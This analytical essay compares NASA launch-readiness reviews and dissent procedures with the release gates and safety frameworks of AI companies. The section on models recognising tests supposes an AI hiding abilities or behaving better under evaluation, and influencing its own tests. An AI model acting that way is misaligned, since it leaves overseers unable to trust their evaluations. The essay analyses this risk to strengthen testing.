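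Officials did not discuss the October foam loss at Columbia's readiness review in January 2003. About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January, a 1.67-pound piece of bipod foam broke away and knocked a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole during reentry on 1 February and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. While Columbia was still in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had written in an email that the October rationale for continuing to fly was "lousy". The accident investigation board thought she was more concerned with what the foam meant for later flights than with the danger to Columbia.

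The board also found that the schedule had influenced these decisions. NASA's leaders had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for the last part of the American core of the International Space Station. Classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly would have put that date at risk, because teams would have had to resolve the anomaly first.

Engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The accident investigation board concluded that the engineers had to prove the wing was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The board recommended putting technical requirements, and any waivers of them, under an authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA has since given that role to its technical authorities.

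### The ice-frost ramps

NASA removed the bipod ramps after the accident. But on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off another structure, the protuberance air-load (PAL) ramp. NASA removed that ramp too. The greatest remaining concern was the ice-frost ramps, 37 pieces of foam that kept ice off the brackets holding cables and pressure lines to the tank. They became the main subject of dispute before the next flight, STS-121, which NASA hoped to launch on 1 July 2006.

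Engineers had cut up the foam on one tank, an eighth of an inch at a time, and found cracks where thick foam lay on top of other foam. In NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), shuttle program manager Wayne Hale said that the cracks could clearly release debris but that his engineers could not yet explain exactly how. Gerstenmaier, the associate administrator for space operations, added that something seemed to be preventing larger losses and that nobody knew what.

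These ramps had shed only small pieces in the past. The heaviest known piece weighed 0.121 pounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, though other reports put it at 0.09. Computer models suggested that the ramps could shed pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, which might destroy a shuttle if they hit the wrong place at the wrong moment.

A safety panel at Marshall raised a more basic problem with the limits. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin) quotes the panel's finding that the allowed loss of 0.08 pounds was based on what the manufacturing process could achieve. The panel believed a limit based on safety would be about 0.004 pounds, so a tank could meet every requirement and still destroy the shuttle.

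NASA rated risks on a grid with four levels of likelihood and three of severity. *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006) describes how engineers disagreed over whether the foam ramps on the shuttle's fuel tank belonged in the worst box, "probable/catastrophic". NASA eventually put them there, and STS-121 became the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

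Hale took the rating to mean that he could not accept the risk by himself. He recommended flying a limited number of missions while engineers redesigned the ramps, but he passed the decision up to the agency's leaders, which Mulloy had not done with the O-ring constraint.

### Two no-go votes

The readiness review ended on 17 June after two days of argument in a room that held about 250 people. Gerstenmaier polled the board, and everyone answered "go" except Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer.

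The certificate of flight readiness was printed with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese and O'Connor both crossed them out, signed, and added handwritten notes, which appear in Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006). Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." He added that he would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station. O'Connor was also "no go", because the ramps might cause the loss of the vehicle. But he noted that the administrator had accepted the risk, and wrote that he would not appeal and that he concurred with proceeding.

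Reporters found this confusing, and one asked for a simpler explanation. In Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006), O'Connor explained that he thought the risk was "just barely" more than the shuttle program should accept, and he wanted someone with more authority to decide. Normally a dissent would have led to a second review at a higher level. But the administrator, Michael Griffin, had attended this review and accepted the risk there, so O'Connor recorded both his objection and the result of his appeal on the same form.

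### Griffin's reasons

Griffin argued that advisers advise and the administrator decides. If NASA flew only when everyone agreed, he said, it would not need an administrator.

Griffin did not accept that a loss was "probable", because the ice-frost ramps had not caused one in 114 shuttle flights. The strength of this argument depends on what "probable" means. Griffin took it to mean that a loss was likely during the 16 or so flights that remained. If a loss within 16 flights were as likely as not, the chance of 114 flights without one would be 0.5^(114/16), or less than 1%, so the record is strong evidence against that claim. But Harwood also describes the rating as covering about 100 flights. On that reading, the chance of a clean record is 0.5^(114/100), or about 45%, so the record is hardly any evidence against the rating. Both calculations assume that every flight carried the same risk,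 although this was the first tank to fly without PAL ramps.

Griffin's best argument was that the crew could survive foam damage. Foam from the tank would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and the astronauts could then inspect the damage, try to repair it, or wait on the station for another shuttle. The station could support them for about 82 days. Managers expected to know within ten days of launch whether they needed a rescue, and Atlantis could be ready about 41 days later, which left roughly a month to spare.

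However, the rescue shuttle, Atlantis, would have flown with the same ramps. Serious damage to the first shuttle would suggest that the risk was higher than NASA had thought, so damage to both was more likely than if the risks were independent. Two independent 1% risks, for example, would coincide only once in 10,000 tries. O'Connor acknowledged that launching the rescue would be a difficult decision. Griffin's claim that NASA was not risking the crew was therefore too strong, though the station made the danger much smaller.

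A short delay might not have reduced the risk either. One redesigned ramp had performed worse than the old one in a wind tunnel, and Hale hoped to start putting a better design on tanks in the autumn. Gerstenmaier wanted data from the flight first, including pictures from new cameras, because a change based on a wrong guess could make the tank shed more foam or let ice form. This was a reasonable argument against waiting a few weeks, but a weaker one against waiting for the redesign, which is what O'Connor and Scolese wanted.

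Griffin openly gave the schedule as a reason. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and he did not want extra caution in 2006 to lead to six hurried flights in the last year. He said he was accepting a risk to the program, and that if NASA lost another shuttle he would move to shut the program down. He also said it was not O'Connor's or Scolese's job to worry about the schedule four years ahead.

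### A safety process ignored, or a decision openly owned

Bad weather delayed Discovery's launch twice before it lifted off on 4 July. It landed safely on 17 July, and the shuttle flew 20 more missions without another loss before it retired in 2011. These safe flights don't show whether Griffin was right, because most risky flights end safely.

There is a serious case that NASA ignored its own safety process. Its two most senior technical officials had voted no and the risk was formally unacceptable, but Griffin, the administrator, approved the launch anyway, partly because of the schedule. According to Bergin, a propulsion group drawn from three field centres also rated the risk unacceptable. Because Griffin attended the review himself, nobody took a separate second look.

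I find the other reading more convincing, as far as the process goes.

In 1986 the officials who made the final decision did not know that engineers had objected. In 2006 the administrator heard the objections in person, the dissenters wrote them on the certificate, and he defended his decision in public the same day. O'Connor and Scolese said later that they had been able to argue their case fully. Hale recalled that before Columbia, people who did not understand a rationale stayed quiet in the meeting and complained in the hall afterwards. These are NASA officials' accounts of their own agency, but the signed forms support them.

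A decision made openly can still be a bad one. Griffin relied on a flight record that was weaker than he suggested, and nobody understood why the foam had not come off in larger pieces. His decision was defensible mainly because the crew could take refuge on the station. Challenger's crew had no such refuge, and NASA had not prepared one for Columbia's.

### STS-119, a review that said wait

During STS-126 in November 2008, a piece broke off one of the three valves that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas from the shuttle Endeavour's engines back to the external tank. The flight ended safely, but engineers worried that a fragment could rupture a pipe on a later launch.

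NASA planned to launch the next mission, STS-119, on 12 February 2009 but postponed it several times while engineers studied the valves. Officials met for nearly 14 hours at a readiness review on 20 February and did not clear the flight. Over the next two weeks, engineers tested what a fragment would do to the pipes and developed a better way to check valves for small cracks. Officials cleared the flight at another review on 6 March, and Discovery launched on 15 March, after an unrelated hydrogen leak had forced NASA to call off an earlier attempt. Scolese, who had voted no-go in 2006, was by then NASA's acting administrator.

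NASA had two reasons to wait in 2009 that it did not have before STS-121 in 2006. A broken valve could endanger the crew on the way to orbit, when they could not shelter on the space station. A few weeks of work could also reduce the uncertainty, whereas in 2006 a better ramp was months away. The contrast between the two decisions therefore does not show that NASA had become more cautious.

### Who signs today

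NASA now buys flights to the space station from SpaceX and Boeing through its Commercial Crew Program. The program's certification plan (NASA, 2022) requires the company to show that its vehicle is ready and NASA to check the evidence. Two boards then review the flight, one for the program and one for the whole agency, and their members sign the certificate, which is complete only when it has every signature.

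NASA's associate administrator for space operations makes the final decision at the agency review. Before a crew returns from the station, the agency holds another review, whose board includes the chief engineer, the heads of safety and health, three centre directors and the company's manager. The directorate that represents the astronauts has a role similar to a technical authority's. The chair polls the members and must consider their answers, but is not bound by them.

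If an office cannot meet a statement it has to sign, it files an exception that names the statement. Someone takes responsibility for resolving the exception and presents it to the next review up. An exception normally applies to one mission, and the chair of a review board must approve its closure, including any remaining risk, before the flight. These rules would have made it harder to waive the O-ring constraint as Mulloy did, because the waiver would have had to appear in the papers for the higher review.

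Anyone in the program can raise a formal dissent. Board members must make sure the board discusses it, and the chair must take the disputed decision to a higher level. There, the chair and someone from the dissenter's organisation present the facts they agree on and their separate positions. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator. If officials decide to proceed, they must record the dissent. NASA also keeps an audio recording of the review, as the Rogers Commission recommended.

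After the agency review, the company chairs the mission management team and makes most real-time decisions, but NASA keeps the authority to approve any added risk to the crew. NASA's engineers see less of the design than they did on the shuttle. Kennedy (2018), in *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight*, explains that they endorse only the safety of the flight, and only where they have reviewed the data. Their signature therefore covers less than it did in 2006.

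For Artemis I, the manager of the Space Launch System rocket program chaired that program's last review, and risks above a set level went to more senior officials, according to Kress, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System*.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024. Before launch, engineers found a small helium leak in its propulsion system, and NASA and Boeing decided it was safe to fly without a repair. More leaks appeared in flight, and five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working as it approached the International Space Station. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked.

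Boeing said it was confident that Starliner could bring astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams home safely. NASA's engineers were less sure they could predict how the thrusters would behave. On 24 August, after an agency-level review, NASA announced that the capsule would return empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

NASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner, and they could not meet it. NASA had another way to bring the crew home, and its main drawback was a much longer stay in orbit. The empty capsule's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, just as Discovery's return did not show that Griffin was right.

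The decision to launch looks worse, because thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights and NASA let the crewed test go ahead without fully understanding why. In February 2026 the agency published an investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found failures of leadership and culture as well as of hardware and testing. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, wrote that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The dissent procedure had been in force throughout, so giving people a right to object was not enough to prevent these failures.

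### The Artemis II heat shield

Once Artemis II's four astronauts had left for the Moon, they had no space station to shelter in and could return only in Orion. Its heat shield was nearly identical to the one that had lost pieces of its charred surface on Artemis I.

In December 2024, NASA announced why Orion's heat shield had cracked on Artemis I. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and come in again. Between the two dips, the shield's material, Avcoat, kept producing gas but could not vent it, and the pressure cracked the outer layer. Tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they used higher heating rates, which let the gas escape. Later tests at the lower rates reproduced the cracks.

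NASA chose to shorten the skip and keep the shield. Workers had attached the shield to the capsule before Artemis I flew, and a new one would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, according to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026). NASA said its teams had unanimously agreed that they could develop an acceptable rationale for flying, which is a weaker claim than agreeing that the shield was safe.

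The best-known opponent was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who had flown on the first mission after Columbia. *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026) quotes him calling the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed NASA's investigation. He called the shield "deviant" and said it was not one NASA would have wanted to give its astronauts, but he believed the agency understood the problem.

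In January 2026 Isaacman invited both men to a meeting with NASA's heat shield experts that lasted more than three hours. He said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, the engineers presented an analysis of what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off completely. Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* reports that Camarda left unconvinced.

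Camarda had more access than most outside critics get, but he had no certificate to sign and no formal right of appeal. The meeting came after the administrator had decided, so it was better suited to explaining the decision than to testing it. NASA cleared the shield for flight before the April launch, and the people who objected most strongly were not part of the unanimous "go" at the readiness review.

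In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, predicted that the heat shield would lose some charred material, but less than on Artemis I. The capsule splashed down safely on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported nine spots where the shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

This result is better evidence than a safe landing alone because NASA had explained the damage, predicted that a shorter skip would reduce it, and then measured a drop of about 91%. Nobody had confirmed a comparable prediction about the O-rings or the bipod foam. But one flight cannot show how likely a disaster was beforehand. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* notes that Camarda had compared the decision to Russian roulette, as Feynman had done with the O-rings. NASA has changed the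 heat shield material for Artemis III so that gas can escape more easily.

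## The first AI release gates, 2019–2024, and whether a release resembles a launch

When AI companies first had to decide whether a model was safe to release, they had no comparable history of reviews and accidents to draw on. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It released only a much smaller version, called this an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

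Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Others could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version, much less so than the full one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
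| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) said that the gaps between the stages of GPT-2's release allowed time to analyse the risks and benefits. OpenAI also let outside researchers study the full model early, and their results were not very reassuring. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to be useful, but the one it published with the full model caught about 95 percent.

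That gap matters a lot when few articles are machine-written. If 1 article in 100 is machine-written and a detector errs 5 percent of the time on both human and machine writing, only about 16 percent of the articles it flags will be machine-written. If it errs 0.1 percent of the time, the figure is 91 percent.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, citing among its reasons a Cornell University survey in which people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. That comparison was fair for this one decision, but the version released in May had scored 6.07. A company that compares each model only with the last can take many small steps without ever deciding whether the total change is acceptable. OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plan, but it had not said which findings would be enough.

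Withholding a model also removes less danger than a no-go at NASA, which keeps the rocket on the ground, because others may soon release something similar. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August, though neither had a background in language models. OpenAI had expected this, and hoped mainly to give researchers and governments more time.

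### The joint safety board and the tests in India

In 2021 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint review process for new models, which Microsoft (2023) described in a document for the British government's AI summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Teams prepared written evidence for the board, and Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. As described, this process was much closer to a readiness review than the GPT-2 process had been.

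It is less clear whether the board controlled what reached users. Microsoft tested a chatbot in India in late 2022, months before it released one to the wider public in its Bing search engine. Semafor found a post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user reported that the bot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied seemed not to know what the users were talking about.

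In February 2023 the public version unsettled a New York Times columnist. Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of lab testing, but users in India had already found the problem and reported it to Microsoft.

People disagree about which model Microsoft tested there and whether the board had approved it. Some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot contained GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, said colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the tests without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. The New York Times report of June 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, included a denial from a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, who said at the time that the tests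 had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, supported Kokotajlo's account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to Courthouse News, she said the tests in India began without safety approval. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) adds that she identified the model as GPT-4. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

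Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and both former employees had become critics of OpenAI. But Microsoft's statements are incomplete. In 2023 a spokesperson told Futurism that the chat feature was based on "earlier models", without saying whose models they were. Shaw's reference to a predecessor of the board also does not fit easily with Microsoft's claim that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. It seems more likely than not that some version of GPT-4 reached users in India before the board had approved it.

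The wording of the trigger may have contributed, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a limited test in one country was a "first release". NASA's lightning standard avoids such arguments by requiring operators to follow every rule that might apply.

OpenAI also had limited power over its partner. Microsoft went ahead with adding GPT-4 to Bing despite OpenAI's warning to move slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. NASA's George Hardy at least said, on the night before the Challenger launch, that he would not launch over his contractor's objection.

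Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until late 2023, said in a deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Toner also said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear way to test them for safety.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them. It also promised to define the fourth level before it trained any model at the third, so that the limits would exist before anyone had a model waiting for release.

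OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. OpenAI's leaders made these decisions, and the board of directors could reverse them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and planned to implement it by early 2025.

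These policies improved on the GPT-2 process by stating in advance which test results would matter. But each company wrote its own limits, ran or commissioned the tests and could later change the policy.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this kind. The companies would choose the thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

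OpenAI had announced its new model GPT-4o a week before the summit. In July the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later rated the model's overall risk as medium, which its framework allowed, so the complaint was about how OpenAI had gathered its evidence. A week might be long enough for a fixed set of tests, but probably not if testers find something unexpected and need to investigate it.

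### Apollo, Challenger and the case for the comparison

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay from about April 2026, presents the Moon landings as an example for AI companies and Challenger as a warning. In its account, each Apollo mission had to meet defined criteria before the next could fly, and review boards could halt the program. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months and redesigned the capsule. The essay argues that AI companies are repeating Challenger's pattern, because each release without a catastrophe makes the next one seem safer, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to wait. It calls for an independent body with the power to halt progress from one level of capability to the next, and for outside testers to have at least 60 business days.

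The essay oversimplifies the history. It claims that NASA never skipped a step or redefined a milestone to suit the schedule, but in 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon instead of testing it in Earth orbit as planned, partly because the lunar lander was late. The essay also says that information about the O-rings flowed upward before the Challenger accident, but the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection. This matters for AI companies because giving a senior official the power to halt a release does little good if warnings stay on a support forum and never reach that official.

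The comparison still has a sound basis. A launch and a release each follow months or years of work and may be impossible to undo. Managers usually face a deadline while customers or competitors wait, and they rely on tests that cannot fully reproduce real use. Thiokol had never fired a complete motor as cold as Challenger's, and Microsoft's staff had not held the conversations that millions of strangers would have with Bing.

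### Taking a model back

A company that runs a model as a service can restrict it or switch it off after release, whereas a rocket cannot be called back after liftoff. Microsoft introduced Bing Chat through a limited preview, and it capped the number of exchanges in a conversation because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. NASA could not have tested Challenger's joints with a similarly limited launch.

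Publishing a model's weights, however, is even more final than a launch. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after November 2019, and people can still copy and modify it. Publishing weights therefore deserves at least as much caution as a launch with a comparable possible loss.

Switching off a hosted model limits harm only after someone has noticed it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this point in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, and recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it and whether recovery is possible afterwards. For example, a company can correct a rude chatbot but cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

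A limited release can miss rare but serious harms. Suppose a service will eventually handle 10 million conversations a day, and the company first opens it to 1 percent of that traffic for 30 days, or 3 million conversations. If one conversation in a million causes serious harm, the company should expect three cases during the trial, with only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. If the rate is one in 100 million, there is a 97 percent chance of seeing none, even though the full service would cause about 36 cases a year.

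Releasing a hosted AI system in stages is more like a series of test flights than a single launch. The company will find common faults if somebody reads the complaints, but for rare and severe harms it still has to rely mainly on evidence from before the release.

### Margins and the standard for critical systems

Engineers can measure a rocket's temperatures and pressures and compare them with the levels at which its parts fail. AI companies have no equivalent scale. If a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, nobody can say how close it is to being able to cause a disaster, or whether a model that completes 45 percent would be much more dangerous.

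Bloomfield and Rushby set out the steps engineers follow for critical systems such as an aircraft's flight controls. The engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the finished version meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble an assurance case, a structured argument about how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that judgment.

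AI developers have trouble both identifying hazards and verifying a model's behaviour. A general-purpose model has no fixed environment in which to look for hazards, whereas aviation authorities certify software only as part of a particular aircraft. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, so developers test it from the outside, including by red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods give "very low confidence".

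For extreme risks, engineers seek failure rates such as one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A million copies of an AI model could accumulate those hours in about four months, but the hours would have to resemble future use, including use by attackers who change their methods, and someone would have to recognise every failure. In aviation, engineers' understanding of the design provides much of the assurance that testing cannot.

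NASA has also launched without well-understood margins, as it did with the space shuttle's O-rings. AI resembles the parts of spaceflight that engineers understood least, which is a reason to copy NASA's rules on evidence and dissent. The resemblance doesn't justify accepting NASA's level of risk, because astronauts consent to the danger, while a model can harm people who have never used it.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a separate and thoroughly checked component that blocks dangerous behaviour. They say relying on adjustments to the model itself is like a "fox guarding the henhouse". A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is true of a limit on a machine's speed, but less clearly so of scientific advice that is harmless in one project and dangerous in another.

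They also admit that the traditional process is hard to apply to general-purpose models, and suggest working through representative uses in detail. This seems more useful than demanding a one-in-a-billion failure rate, which no developer could demonstrate for such a model. They say no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to verify that a system met its requirements. The requirements themselves were inadequate, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where a single faulty sensor could trigger a dangerous response. A model could likewise stay below every threshold in a framework and cause a kind of harm the framework does not mention.

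Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argued that the Seoul commitments focused too narrowly on malicious users and future models. Imperfect systems could cause widespread damage without a malicious user, for example by spreading mediocre information and weakening trust in institutions.

### When the model can recognise a test

An AI model, unlike an O-ring, may be able to infer from its instructions that it is being tested, and it may then hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use.

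Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test always passes a safe model and passes a dangerous one 20% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 75% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then passes a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%. Repeating the test may not help, because the model can recognise it again.

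NASA's tests have misled engineers too, as with Orion's heat shield before Artemis I, but the engineers could correct the tests once they knew the cause. AI testers can also make their tests more realistic, though a more capable model may notice smaller differences between a test and real use. They also have to consider whether the model could have recognised the test, which launch criteria never had to cover.

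A model can also affect the tests used to evaluate it. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for that model's own evaluation. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence its own tests. The essay proposes that a separate team check any part of a test that the model helped build, using a different model or no AI. This is a reasonable extension of NASA's practice of having people outside a program check its work.

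### Harm before release

A gate at public release comes too late if the model can do damage during training or internal use, as incidents during testing in 2026 showed. This weakens the comparison with a launch, although spacecraft can also be dangerous before they fly. The Apollo 1 fire of January 1967 broke out during a test on the launch pad, weeks before the planned flight.

NASA handles dangers of this kind by setting limits on earlier steps as well. For the later shuttle flights, it had one set of temperature limits for fuelling and another for launch. An AI company can similarly require a decision before it lets employees use a model, or before it gives the model access to the internet. OpenAI's 2023 framework already set one level of risk at which the company would withhold a model and a higher level at which it would stop developing one.

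Earlier decisions rely on less evidence. Before training begins there is no model to test, so developers must extrapolate from smaller ones. After training, they can test the model in isolation before anyone uses it for real work. But those tests are an early form of use, so the company also needs rules for when they may begin.

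## Who can stop an AI release under the rules now in force

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. At each company, executives or an internal committee make that decision. Outsiders can inspect more than they could a year earlier, but companies don't need an American regulator's approval to release a model, and the European Union's main power is to order a model off the market after release.

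The companies change these rules often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta replaced its own framework the same month. OpenAI's last full version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new one was coming. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page doesn't list one among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 text probably still applies.

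### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts write a Risk Report on what the company's models can do, how the models behave and how well the safeguards work. Colleagues check the report for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can proceed.

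The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so the officer can presumably refuse. But the governance rules don't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also works for the company that wants to release the model, whereas NASA's technical authorities get their funding from outside the program they check.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no shares in the company, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the executives had to tell both bodies before deploying a model. Now the executives need approval from the board and the Trust only if a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, plays a major role in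 the decision.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so employees may be using the model before outsiders can read about those risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, so some checking happens before employees use the model.

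Outside reviewers are guaranteed a role in two situations. The Trust can request an external review at any time, and Anthropic must commission one if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The Trust approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

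Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. At least 200 employees also see the full Risk Report. These are good protections against someone hiding a breach, but they do less for an engineer who thinks a decision was wrong even though it followed the policy. That engineer can criticise the draft, and the board will see the criticism, but they can't force the decision to a higher level as a dissenter at NASA can.

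### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

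OpenAI's staff write a report on what the model can do and, if it reaches a threshold, another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Michael Griffin described his role at NASA similarly when he overruled two no-go votes in 2006.

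The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's change of corporate structure that also let the committee require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the framework's requirements.

The OpenAI committee's right to block a release is the clearest at any of the four companies. OpenAI agreed to it with state officials, so the company can't drop it as easily as a clause in its own policy. But the committee hears about major releases mainly from the company's leaders. NASA's top officials could also have stopped the Challenger launch, and nobody told them that engineers had objected.

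Employees can report suspected breaches through an internal procedure, and OpenAI undertakes to investigate. The framework gives them no vote.

It is hard to judge how much the framework requires. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the requirements behind that phrase as stronger than before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This objection seems right, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small.

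OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a gate before release. It argues that a company should need structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It describes full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as an "aspirational north star". At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

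### Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Separate reviews cover the applications that use a model, so a product can be reviewed again after its model has been approved. Under Google's February 2025 framework, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go into general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. That wording does not identify the body's members or show whether one member could block a release.

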